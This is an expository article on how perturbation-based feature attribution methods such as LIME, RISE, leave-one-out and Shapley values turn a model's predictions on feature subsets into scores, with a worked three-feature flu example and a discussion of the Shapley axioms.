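# How Shapley values and LIME turn predictions on feature subsets into attributions: linear summaries of perturbation explanations

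## Perturbing features and recording the predictions

A feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a score. The score is positive if the feature raised the prediction and negative if it lowered it. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the attribution method LIME with the example of a model that predicts flu from a patient's record. Sneezing and headache get positive scores, and the absence of fatigue gets a negative one. A doctor can compare these scores with her own knowledge before deciding whether to trust the prediction. The scores form the attribution vector φ, with one entry φ_i for each feature i.

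Attributions are easy to compute for a linear model. The model multiplies each feature value by a coefficient and adds up the products, so the product for feature i is an obvious score for that feature. As Chen, Covert and colleagues point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), this score compares the feature with a value of zero, which may have no particular meaning. Deep networks and large ensembles of decision trees have no such coefficients. Their output comes from a very long chain of operations, so nobody can read a feature's role off the parameters.

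Hiding features gets around this, because anyone who can run the model, even without access to its inside, can hide a feature, run the model again and compare the two outputs. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) count 26 published methods based on this idea. They connect it with John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which tests whether something is a cause by removing it and checking whether the effect disappears. Here the effect is the model's output, so if hiding the headache lowers the flu score, that is a fact about the model and would hold even if headaches had nothing to do with flu.

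Hiding one feature at a time can miss what a model depends on. Suppose a record contains the patient's temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. If only one is hidden, the model may still use the other, so both look irrelevant. The dependence on temperature shows up only when both are hidden. Many methods therefore hide features in combinations. We number the features 1 to d and write v_S for the model's prediction when the features in a subset S are left intact and all the others are hidden. For example, if S = {1, 3}, features 1 and 3 keep their true values and the rest are hidden.

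### What to put in the gap

Most models accept only complete inputs. A model trained on height, weight and age cannot run on height and age alone, so it needs a substitute for the weight. The rule for supplying this substitute is called the removal method, and most of the literature uses one of three. In the formulas below, f is the model, x is the input being explained, and R is the set of hidden features, those not in S.

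The simplest rule replaces each hidden feature with a fixed baseline value b:

v_S = f(x_S, b_R)

Ribeiro and colleagues hid regions of an image by painting them grey. According to *Inpainting Insights* (2026), LIME for images now uses the mean colour of the hidden region by default. Using a baseline value like this takes only one run of the model per subset, but the value is hard to choose because tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point (*Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, 2026). Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model on height, weight and gender, with zero as the baseline for every feature. If men are coded as 0, hiding a man's gender changes nothing, because the baseline is also 0. If men are coded as 1, hiding it changes his gender to female and moves the prediction by 10, even though the two models and the two inputs are equivalent. Using an average value as the baseline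 avoids this particular problem, but the input then describes a person who is half male and half female.

The second rule draws replacements from the data and averages the predictions:

v_S = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

Here X_R follows the marginal distribution of the hidden features, which is their distribution in the whole dataset, regardless of the intact features' values. To hide a patient's weight, one can substitute the weights of 100 other patients in turn and average the 100 predictions. If several features are hidden, their replacements for each prediction all come from the same patient, so they fit each other but may not fit the intact features. For example, a very tall patient may receive the weight of a very small one. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) notes that the method routinely runs the model on combinations that never occur in practice.

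The third rule avoids such combinations by averaging only over replacements that are plausible given the intact features:

v_S = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

This is the conditional distribution. If weight is known and body mass index is hidden, only index values that are plausible for that weight are used. The formula is hard to compute because a dataset may have few exact matches for the known values. Chen and colleagues give the example of conditioning on a height of 5.879 feet, where the only person of exactly that height may be the one whose prediction needs explaining. In practice, researchers have to fit another model, either to generate plausible replacement values or to estimate the average prediction directly, and that model's errors carry over into v_S.

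The rules can give very different predictions for the same model and input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the example f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, where the input is (1, 1) and the two features are always equal in the data. Suppose both are 0 half of the time and 1 the other half, and we hide feature 2. A baseline of zero gives a prediction of 1 × 0 = 0. The marginal distribution gives the average of 0 and 1, which is 0.5. The conditional distribution gives 1, because feature 1 is 1 and feature 2 must equal it. Marginal and conditional removal give the same prediction if the features are independent, but generally not otherwise.

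Researchers have argued for years about whether conditional or marginal removal is right. Covert and colleagues show that, for a given data distribution, conditional removal is the only rule that makes predictions on different subsets consistent with one another under the laws of probability. But it can make a feature appear important even though the model never uses it. Chen and colleagues cite a mortality model that did not take body mass index as an input. Conditional removal still gave the index high importance because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model did use. This is useful to an auditor who suspects that a model picks up a protected characteristic through its correlates, but unhelpful to an engineer looking for a fault in the model. Papers also disagree about which rule is the usual one. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation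 Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, while *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) finds that the marginal version has become dominant. The second paper adds that the most widely used software computes the marginal version, so most attributions in practice probably rest on it.

What follows doesn't depend on how the dispute is resolved, because all three rules produce one number v_S for each subset S. Each rule averages the model's output over some distribution of replacements, and *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) writes all three as one formula.

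### The prediction vector and its size

The prediction vector v lists the model's prediction for every subset of intact features, from the empty subset to the full one. Each feature is either intact or hidden, so v has 2^d entries for d features. The entry for the full subset is the ordinary prediction f(x). The model, the input and the removal method together determine v. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) found in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* that classifiers give unreliable probabilities on inputs altered in this way, so the entries of v may not be trustworthy.

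Language models usually sample their output at random, so two runs on the same part of a prompt can give different values of v_S. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) avoid this in *llmSHAP* by storing the first result for each subset and reusing it whenever that subset recurs. Marginal removal needs the same precaution when its replacements are drawn at random.

The length of v doubles with each added feature, so ten features give 1,024 entries and twenty give 1,048,576. With marginal removal and 100 replacement rows, ten features require 102,400 runs of the model. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for a complete evaluation at about 20 features. Images and long texts far exceed that limit if every pixel or word counts as a feature.

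Grouping features reduces the number of possible subsets. In an image the features are usually superpixels, patches of adjacent pixels with similar colour, each hidden or kept as a whole. This turns thousands of pixels into a few hundred units, according to *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025), but even 200 superpixels have about 10^60 subsets. In a text the unit can be a word, a sentence or a passage. Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CafGa*, let users define the units themselves, partly to save computation and partly because single words miss meaning that several words carry together. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) splits prompts into roughly 15 to 24 sentences. This gives between 32,768 and almost 17 million subsets, of which the method evaluates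 at most 1,000.

The other reason to group features is readability. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that no user can make sense of hundreds or thousands of significant scores, and that the units of an explanation should be things a person recognises, whatever the model uses internally. They acknowledge, however, that if a model classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no list of present and absent superpixels can explain the prediction, because the tone is not in any one patch.

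The grouping determines d and what each feature means, so a different grouping poses a different problem. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) measured how the grouping affects the stability of LIME's rankings on scanned invoices, budgets and forms. They ran LIME repeatedly on the same page with fresh random perturbations and compared the rankings of the regions. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.43 with Quickshift, a superpixel algorithm designed for natural images. It was 0.93 with text boxes found by character recognition and 0.98 with a plain 4 × 4 grid. The plain grid's high correlation suggests that much of the gain comes from having few regions, and less from following the layout of the page. Consistent with this, the correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.62 when they combined the text boxes with finer and finer grids, from 4 × 4 up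 to 30 × 10.

### Three separate choices

Covert and colleagues found that three choices fully specify each of the 26 methods they examined. The first is how to remove features. The second is which model behaviour to explain. This is often the prediction for one input, but it can also be the error on that input or over a whole dataset. The third is how to summarise the results, for instance as one score per feature or as a short list of the features that matter most.

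Any option for one choice can be combined with any option for the others, and many well-known methods differ in only one choice. Occlusion and RISE, two methods for images, both set hidden features to zero and both explain a prediction. Occlusion scores a feature by how much the prediction drops when that feature alone is hidden, while RISE uses the average prediction over random subsets that contain the feature. SHAP and SAGE both use Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors, and both can use conditional removal, but SHAP explains one prediction and SAGE explains the error over a dataset. Covert and colleagues combined the options to build more than 60 new methods for their experiments.

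Separating the three choices also shows which one a criticism applies to. The objection that a grey baseline is arbitrary is about the removal method, and changing the summary won't resolve it. From here on, the behaviour to explain is the prediction for one input, and the removal method can be any of the three. We focus on the third choice, which is how to turn the 2^d entries of v into d scores. For several popular methods, this step amounts to multiplying v by a fixed matrix.

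### A three-feature example

The raw material for most summaries is the marginal contribution. The marginal contribution of feature i to a subset S that does not contain it is the change in the prediction when i joins:

v_{S ∪ {i}} − v_S

The term "marginal contribution" comes from game theory, where the usual example is a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's marginal contribution is the extra profit the company makes when she joins a given group of colleagues. It can be large with one group and zero with another, just as a feature's marginal contribution to a prediction can depend on which other features are present.

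A small invented case will serve throughout. A model estimates the probability of flu from three features, which one can picture as fever (1), cough (2) and headache (3). Its eight predictions are:

| Features left intact | Prediction |
|---|---|
| none | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.8 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.3 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.2 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.9 |

In this order the prediction vector is v = (0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.8, 0.3, 0.2, 0.9). Each feature can join four different subsets, so it has four marginal contributions:

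| Feature | Joins the empty subset | Joins one other feature | Joins both others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 (with 2), 0.2 (with 3) | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 (with 1), 0.1 (with 3) | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 (with 1), 0.0 (with 2) | 0.1 |

Fever (feature 1) and cough (feature 2) interact. Fever alone raises the prediction by 0.2 and cough alone by 0.1, but together they raise it by 0.7, which is 0.4 more than the sum of their separate effects. Feature 3 has little effect. It changes the prediction only when fever and cough are both present, and then by 0.1. Adding fever therefore raises the prediction by 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 or 0.7, depending on which other features are present, and a single score for fever requires choosing how to weight these four values.

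## Attributions as a fixed matrix applied to the predictions

The simplest way to turn the eight predictions of the flu example into a score for fever is to multiply each prediction by a fixed coefficient and add up the products. A second list of coefficients gives the score for cough, and a third gives the score for headache. Stacked on top of one another, the lists form a matrix, and the whole calculation becomes

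φ = Av

The summary matrix A has one row for each feature and one column for each feature subset, so its size is d by 2^d. For a single feature i the formula reads

φ_i = Σ_S A_{i,S} v_S

where the sum runs over all subsets S. The entry A_{i,S} is the weight of the prediction on S in the score of feature i. If the entry is positive, a higher prediction on S raises the score. If it is negative, a higher prediction lowers the score, and if it is zero, that prediction has no influence. A rule for computing attributions is a linear summary if a single matrix A reproduces it for every possible v. The same A then serves for every model and every input with d features, and for any removal method, because those choices affect only v.

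Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, take this form from Weber's 1988 work on how to reward the players in a cooperative game. If a player's reward is linear in what the different groups of players achieve, it is a sum of those achievements weighted by a fixed list of constants for that player. In the literature on explanations, Covert and colleagues began with a more general "explanation mapping", which is any function that takes the predictions on all subsets and returns either d scores or a set of selected features. Lin and colleagues narrowed this to matrices so that they could calculate how far attributions can move when predictions change. They showed that leave-one-out, RISE, the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and LIME's regression (without feature selection) all have the form Av. Decker and colleagues then called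 such methods "linear summary strategies".

Gevaert and Saeys call the entries of the matrix aggregation coefficients and index them by the hidden features, whereas Lin and colleagues use the intact features. A coefficient that Gevaert and Saeys list under the empty set therefore belongs in the column for the full set here. Gevaert and Saeys also prove that the coefficients exist, even if no one has derived them, whenever the attribution depends only on the predictions with features hidden and both the removal and the attribution are linear in the model. They use this result to cover LIME on tabular data but leave out LIME on images, because the number of segments varies from one image to the next. For one image with a fixed segmentation, d is fixed and this problem does not arise.

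### Three simple matrices

Leave-one-out takes the full prediction and subtracts the prediction with one feature hidden. Include-one takes the prediction with only one feature intact and subtracts the prediction with everything hidden. RISE averages the predictions over all subsets that contain the feature. The table gives their matrices for three features, with the predictions of the flu example in the top row.

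| | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction v | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | |
| Leave-one-out, fever (1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Leave-one-out, cough (2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Leave-one-out, headache (3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Include-one, fever (1) | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
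| Include-one, cough (2) | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Include-one, headache (3) | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| RISE, fever (1) | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0.575 |
| RISE, cough (2) | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.525 |
| RISE, headache (3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.375 |

Columns that contain only zeros correspond to predictions that a method doesn't need. Leave-one-out and include-one each need d + 1 predictions, so for 20 features they take 21 runs of the model (with a baseline) instead of 1,048,576. RISE uses every subset except the empty one. In practice it draws subsets at random, hiding each feature with probability 0.5, so every subset is equally likely and all the non-zero entries in its matrix equal 1/2^(d−1).

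Leave-one-out and include-one need few predictions, but each uses only one marginal contribution per feature and misses the rest. Gevaert and Saeys discuss the function f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of zero. At the input (1, 2), hiding feature 1 leaves the maximum at 2, so leave-one-out gives feature 1 a score of zero. When feature 2 is already hidden, adding feature 1 raises the output from 0 to 1, so include-one gives it a score of 1.

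RISE uses many subsets, but it can give a high score to a feature that hardly affects the prediction. In the flu model, headache hardly matters, yet it receives 0.375, about two thirds of the score for fever. The average prediction over the four subsets without headache is already 0.35, so including headache raises the average by only 0.025. If headache had no effect at all, the full prediction would be 0.8 instead of 0.9, and RISE would still give headache a score of 0.35.

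Gevaert and Saeys show the consequence of this with a game in which three players achieve 1, 2 and 4 alone and 8 together. Player 1 adds exactly 1 to any group, but the average result of the groups that include player 1 is 4.25. If player 2 then adds 3 more to every group it joins, player 1's average rises to 5.75 although player 1 still adds exactly 1, which Gevaert and Saeys call freeloading.

The flaw does not change the ranking of the features. Each RISE score equals the average of all eight predictions, 0.3625, plus half the difference between the average with the feature and the average without it. Because every score includes the same constant, a heat map that shows only which regions of an image score higher than others is unaffected. However, the score of 0.375 is not headache's contribution to the prediction.

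### Desirable properties as conditions on the matrix

The trouble with headache comes from weights that do not cancel. Suppose feature i never changes the prediction, so v_{S ∪ {i}} = v_S for every subset S without i. Its score is then the sum, over all those subsets, of (A_{i,S ∪ {i}} + A_{i,S}) v_S. This sum is zero for every possible v only if each bracket is zero:

A_{i,S ∪ {i}} = −A_{i,S}

This is the dummy property as a condition on A. The prediction with the feature and the prediction without it must have equal and opposite weights. Pairing up the entries turns the score into a weighted sum of marginal contributions:

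φ_i = Σ_{S without i} p_i(S) (v_{S ∪ {i}} − v_S), with p_i(S) = A_{i,S ∪ {i}}

Leave-one-out and include-one satisfy the condition, with two non-zero entries in each row of their matrices. RISE fails the condition because its matrix has no negative entries to balance the positive ones.

The weights p_i(S) could still be negative or very large. Lin and colleagues therefore require boundedness: a feature's score must lie between its smallest and largest marginal contributions. A linear summary is bounded exactly when the weights p_i(S) are non-negative and add up to 1, so that the score is a weighted average. In each row of A, the entries for subsets with the feature then add up to 1 and the entries for subsets without it add up to −1. Game theorists call such summaries probabilistic values, because p_i is a probability distribution over the subsets that feature i can join. Any probabilistic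 value gives fever between 0.2 and 0.7 and headache between 0 and 0.1. In this example, include-one and leave-one-out give the two endpoints of the range for every feature, and RISE's 0.375 for headache is far outside headache's range.

Symmetry concerns pairs of features. If exchanging feature i for feature j never changes the prediction, whatever other features are present, the two must get the same score. For a probabilistic value this forces p_i(S) to depend only on the number of features in S. The result is a semivalue. Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026), in *Seeing Through Distractions*, write it as an average over subset sizes:

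φ_i = Σ_k w_k m_i(k)

Here m_i(k) is the average marginal contribution of feature i to subsets of size k, and the weights w_k are non-negative and add up to 1. For the flu model these averages are:

| Feature | Size 0 | Size 1 | Size 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever (1) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Cough (2) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Headache (3) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Include-one puts all its weight on subset size 0, and leave-one-out puts all its weight on size 2. Fever is 0.1 ahead of cough at every size, so every semivalue scores it 0.1 higher, and headache always comes last. Here the choice among semivalues changes the scores but not their order, though with other models it can change the order too.

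Efficiency is a condition on the columns of A. The sum of all attributions is Σ_S (Σ_i A_{i,S}) v_S, and efficiency requires this to equal the full prediction minus the prediction with everything hidden. The column for the full set must therefore add up to 1, the column for the empty set to −1, and every other column to 0. In the flu example, the attributions should add up to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. They add up to 1.4 for leave-one-out, 0.3 for include-one and 1.475 for RISE, so none of the three satisfies efficiency.

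One way to guarantee efficiency is to add the features one at a time in some order and credit each with the change it causes in the prediction. If cough comes first, then headache, then fever, cough gets 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, headache gets 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 and fever gets 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The total is 0.8 because the intermediate predictions cancel, each being added once and subtracted once. The order fever, cough, headache gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, which also add up to 0.8. Averages over several orders have the same total, whatever the probability of each order, and are called random-order values. Gevaert and Saeys report that Weber also proved the converse, that a probabilistic value is efficient only if it is a random-order value.

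Any probability distribution over the orders is allowed. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) describes a series of methods that differ only in this distribution. *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) mentions one whose distribution reflects a known causal structure among the features. Such a method generally gives up symmetry, because it treats two features differently according to their place in the order. The Shapley value is the only summary that is both a semivalue and a random-order value.

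The names of these classes vary between papers. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) uses the names as above. In *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026), a "probabilistic value" has weights that depend only on subset size, and a "semi-value" is a probabilistic value that also satisfies a consistency axiom.

Researchers disagree about how much these properties should count in choosing an explanation. Covert and colleagues prefer the Shapley value because it satisfies the most of them, though they accept that the importance of efficiency may depend on the use. Il Idrissi and colleagues think efficiency is the property that matters, because it ties the scores to the quantity being studied, and that the standard axioms otherwise give little support to any method of explaining models. Their main reason is that the axioms govern only the step from v to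 φ, so an A that satisfies them cannot make up for a poor choice of removal method.

The dummy property guarantees a zero score only for a feature that never changes v, and a feature the model never uses can still change v. Under conditional removal, the mortality model discussed earlier gave high importance to body mass index, which it did not take as input. The matrix worked correctly in that case, because hiding the index did change the entries of v. Sarpong and Commey likewise consider the definition of v often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution. The conditions on A still help rule out summaries such as RISE when someone wants to read the scores as contributions, but they leave much undecided, including whether fever gets 0.2 or 0.7.

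### What linearity implies

Averaging two prediction vectors also averages their attributions. This is useful for ensembles, which combine models by averaging their outputs. Suppose a second flu model looks only at headache and predicts 0.5 when headache is intact and 0.1 when it is hidden. Leave-one-out gives its features the scores (0, 0, 0.4). The first model's scores were (0.7, 0.6, 0.1), so the averaged model's scores must be (0.35, 0.3, 0.25). Direct calculation confirms this. For fever, the averaged prediction falls from 0.7 with everything intact to 0.35 with fever hidden, a drop of 0.35.

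The rule holds for all three removal methods if the models share the same features and the same distribution of replacements, because each method averages the model's output over that distribution. It does not hold for an ensemble that takes a majority vote. Lin and colleagues point out that several research groups average the attributions of many models to get closer to those of a correct model. In some cases this is mathematically the same as explaining the averaged model.

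Linearity also determines how the scores for "flu" relate to the scores for "no flu". The probability of no flu is 1 minus the probability of flu. Under any summary with the dummy property, each row of A adds up to zero, so the 1 contributes nothing and the scores for "no flu" are the scores for "flu" with the sign reversed. The rows of RISE add up to 1, so its scores for "no flu" are 0.425 for fever, 0.475 for cough and 0.625 for headache. Headache is hardly evidence at all, but its RISE scores make it look like strong evidence against flu and fairly strong evidence for it.

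None of this holds for a curved transformation of the predictions, the most common being the change from probabilities to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). On this scale the step from 0.8 to 0.9 is larger than the step from 0.4 to 0.5. Leave-one-out on the log-odds of the flu model gives about 3.58 for fever, 3.04 for cough and 0.81 for headache. Fever's score is about 5 times its score on the probability scale and headache's is about 8 times, so no single factor converts one explanation into the other. Leave-one-out keeps the order of the features because it measures every score from the same full prediction, but summaries that average over many subsets can reverse the order.

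The scale can also determine whether the choice of A matters. For example, suppose a model with two features predicts log-odds of −4 when both are hidden, and each feature adds 2. Every marginal contribution is 2, so every probabilistic value gives each feature a score of 2. The corresponding probabilities are 0.018 with no feature, 0.119 with one and 0.5 with both. The features interact on the probability scale, so include-one gives each feature 0.10 while leave-one-out gives it 0.38.

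Papers use different scales. Sarpong and Commey explain the logit in multi-class problems, which is the raw class score from which a network computes its probabilities. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) defines Shapley values on the probability of the predicted label. Two explanations of the same prediction can therefore differ only because their scales differ, and an attribution is hard to interpret when its scale isn't stated.

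### Summaries that no fixed matrix can reproduce

Some methods search for a subset of features instead of averaging over subsets. One of the methods that Covert and colleagues describe looks for the smallest subset on which the prediction still reaches a threshold t:

minimise |S| subject to v_S ≥ t

With t = 0.75, the answer for the flu model is fever and cough, where the prediction is 0.8, or (1, 1, 0) written as scores. If that prediction fell to 0.74, only the full set would reach the threshold, and the scores would jump to (1, 1, 1). No fixed matrix can produce this jump, because under φ = Av a small change in one prediction changes the scores in proportion. Halving all the predictions would also halve any linear attribution, but here it would leave no subset that reaches the threshold.

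Other methods drop the threshold and maximise v_S − λ|S|, where λ is a penalty for each feature in the subset. In the flu example, λ = 0.2 selects fever and cough, λ = 0.05 selects all three features, and λ = 0.4 selects none, so the result depends heavily on the user's choice of λ. The selected subset is short and easy to read, but it does not show how much each feature in it matters. Covert and colleagues add that such methods tend to pick only one member of a group of correlated features. In the earlier example of temperature recorded in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, the smallest sufficient subset needs only one of the two, so the other looks irrelevant.

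A summary can also return d graded scores without being linear. Nagarajan and colleagues study the least core, an idea from game theory. It looks for scores x_i that add up to the full prediction and give every subset S a total of at least v_S − ε, with ε as small as possible but not negative:

minimise ε subject to Σ_{i in S} x_i ≥ v_S − ε for every S

This is a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. But its solution is not a linear function of v, because the predictions determine which constraints are binding.

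Nagarajan and colleagues use the least core for features that they call contextual distractors. In a controlled experiment, they added a red marker to every dog image in a dataset and to some of the cat images, so a classifier could learn to associate the marker with dogs. On a cat image, the marker can then lower the score for "cat" when the whole cat is visible but raise it when little of the cat is visible. A semivalue averages over both situations and may give the marker credit. The least core limits that credit because the other features must together receive at least v_S − ε, where S is the complete image without the marker. The marker therefore gets at most its leave-one-out score plus ε. In this experiment and on natural images from the Salient ImageNet dataset, Shapley values often gave distractors more importance than the least core did.

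This is evidence against averaging over small subsets more than against linearity. Leave-one-out is linear, and by definition it gives a distractor a negative score. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the gap between semivalues and the least core shrinks as a semivalue puts more weight on large subsets, provided the distractor's average contribution never increases with subset size. But they warn that such a semivalue can overlook real support that a feature gives in smaller subsets.

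Unlike a fixed matrix, the least core may also allow many sets of scores. If we measure the flu predictions from the starting value of 0.1, the scores (0.7, 0.1, 0) and (0.2, 0.6, 0) both satisfy its conditions with ε = 0. The first set makes fever by far the most important feature, while the second gives that place to cough, so a user needs another rule to choose between them.

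## The Shapley value and the Banzhaf value as matrices

The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, is the random-order value that gives every order of arrival the same probability. Three features can arrive in six orders, and in the flu example these lead to the following credits:

| Order of arrival | Fever (1) | Cough (2) | Headache (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
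| 1, 3, 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Average | 0.433 | 0.333 | 0.033 |

The averages add up to 0.8, the full change in the prediction.

Twenty features have about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, far too many to list, but many of them give a feature the same credit. The credit for feature i depends only on which features came before it. Their sequence makes no difference, and neither does the sequence of the features that come after. Suppose the features before i form a subset T with t members. They can arrive in t! sequences, and the d − t − 1 features after i can arrive in (d − t − 1)! sequences. Out of d! orders, t!(d − t − 1)! therefore credit feature i with its marginal contribution to T:

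φ_i = Σ_{T without i} [t!(d − t − 1)!/d!] (v_{T ∪ {i}} − v_T)

To read off the matrix, we need the weight of each single prediction. If S contains i, then v_S appears with a plus sign, at the moment when i joins the other |S| − 1 features. If S does not contain i, then v_S appears with a minus sign, as the prediction just before i joins. The entries are

A_{i,S} = (|S| − 1)!(d − |S|)!/d! if i is in S

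A_{i,S} = −|S|!(d − |S| − 1)!/d! if i is not in S

For three features this gives:

| | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction v | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | |
| Shapley, fever (1) | −1/3 | 1/3 | −1/6 | −1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | −1/3 | 1/3 | 0.433 |
| Shapley, cough (2) | −1/3 | −1/6 | 1/3 | −1/6 | 1/6 | −1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0.333 |
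| Shapley, headache (3) | −1/3 | −1/6 | −1/6 | 1/3 | −1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0.033 |

Each column of the Shapley matrix sums to the value that efficiency requires. Unlike the leave-one-out and include-one matrices, the Shapley matrix has no zeros, so calculating the scores exactly requires all 2^d predictions. A suitably weighted regression gives the same scores.

### Why no other matrix will do

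Suppose a linear summary is bounded, symmetric and efficient. Boundedness makes each score a weighted average of marginal contributions. Symmetry gives interchangeable features equal scores. We first assume a slightly stronger form, which Gevaert and Saeys call anonymity, where each feature keeps its score when the features are renumbered. Anonymity makes the weight of a marginal contribution depend only on how many features are already present. We write p_t for the weight when t features are present.

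Efficiency then fixes every p_t. Consider the column for a subset S of size s. Each of the s features in S has the entry p_{s−1}, and each of the d − s others has the entry −p_s. The column for the full set must add up to 1 and the columns between the empty and the full set to 0:

d p_{d−1} = 1

s p_{s−1} = (d − s) p_s for 0 < s < d

With three features, the first equation gives p_2 = 1/3. The second gives 2p_1 = p_2, so p_1 = 1/6 and p_0 = 2p_1 = 1/3. The equations therefore uniquely determine the entries in the table.

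The weaker form of symmetry, which Lin and colleagues use, gives the same matrix, but the proof is different. Gevaert and Saeys follow Pradeep Dubey's 1975 proof, which uses prediction vectors that are 1 if all features of some group R are intact and 0 otherwise. Features outside R never change such a prediction, so they get zero. Features in R are interchangeable and their scores must sum to 1, so each gets 1/|R|. Every prediction vector is a weighted sum of such vectors and a constant, so linearity determines the scores for all other prediction vectors.

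Shapley's own axioms group the conditions differently. The entry on the *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics lists three. One is symmetry in the strong form. Another is additivity, which means that the scores for the sum of two games are the sums of their scores. Any scores of the form Av satisfy it. The third combines efficiency with the dummy property. If only the players in a group T ever affect the result, their scores must add up to exactly what T achieves. Boundedness is not listed because it follows from the other conditions. Shapley's games also start from zero, so before applying the axioms to a model, we subtract the prediction with everything hidden.

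### Is additivity a convention?

The usual argument for using Shapley values as explanations is the uniqueness result, which is only as convincing as its axioms. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that any two of symmetry, the dummy property and additivity allow other ways of dividing the total. They doubt additivity, and quote a game theory textbook by Osborne and Rubinstein that calls it "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two", because the sum of two games has no obvious meaning.

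They think additivity suits additive models. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, which is what most people would expect. Their counterexample is the product model f(x) = x₁x₂⋯x_d with independent features that average zero. Hiding any feature makes the expected prediction zero, so every feature gets f(x)/d. For the input (10, 1, 1), each feature gets 10/3, although the first value is ten times as large as the others.

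However, symmetry alone forces the equal scores in this example, with or without additivity. The features are interchangeable in v, because v is zero except for the full set. Leave-one-out also gives them equal scores. Hiding the features lost the information that one input is 10, and a different summary cannot recover it.

Kumar and colleagues also describe a rule without additivity, which gives zero to features that never change the prediction and divides the total equally among the rest. It is efficient and symmetric and has the dummy property, but in the flu example it gives fever, cough and headache 0.267 each. If the full prediction were 0.8 instead of 0.9, headache would drop to zero and the other two would rise to 0.35. For a linear model, every feature with any effect would get the same score. They concede that additivity therefore seems necessary for the scores to be informative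 about an additive model.

An older paper, *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young, 1982), offers a stronger defence by replacing additivity and the dummy property with a condition called strong monotonicity. Under this condition, if a player's marginal contribution to every group is at least as large in one game as in another, the player's score must be at least as large too. The Shapley value is the only symmetric and efficient value that meets this condition. The proof needs only a weaker condition, that a player's score depends solely on that player's own marginal contributions.

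The equal split fails this test. Suppose cough raised the flu prediction by a further 0.09 whenever it was present. Fever's four marginal contributions would stay the same, but its share would rise from 0.267 to 0.297. Anyone who thinks a feature's score should reflect what that feature does has a reason to reject such a rule without assuming additivity. Young's theorem therefore largely answers the objection to additivity, but it still assumes efficiency.

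### Should the scores add up?

Efficiency is harder to defend in general. *Feature Importance* (2023) asks why importance should be additive, especially when features interact. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) says that efficiency may distort the scores of correlated features. Both papers are about how much features help predict an outcome across a population, but the question applies to single predictions too. In the flu model, fever and cough add an extra 0.4 only when both are present, but efficiency still requires that 0.4 to be assigned to individual features.

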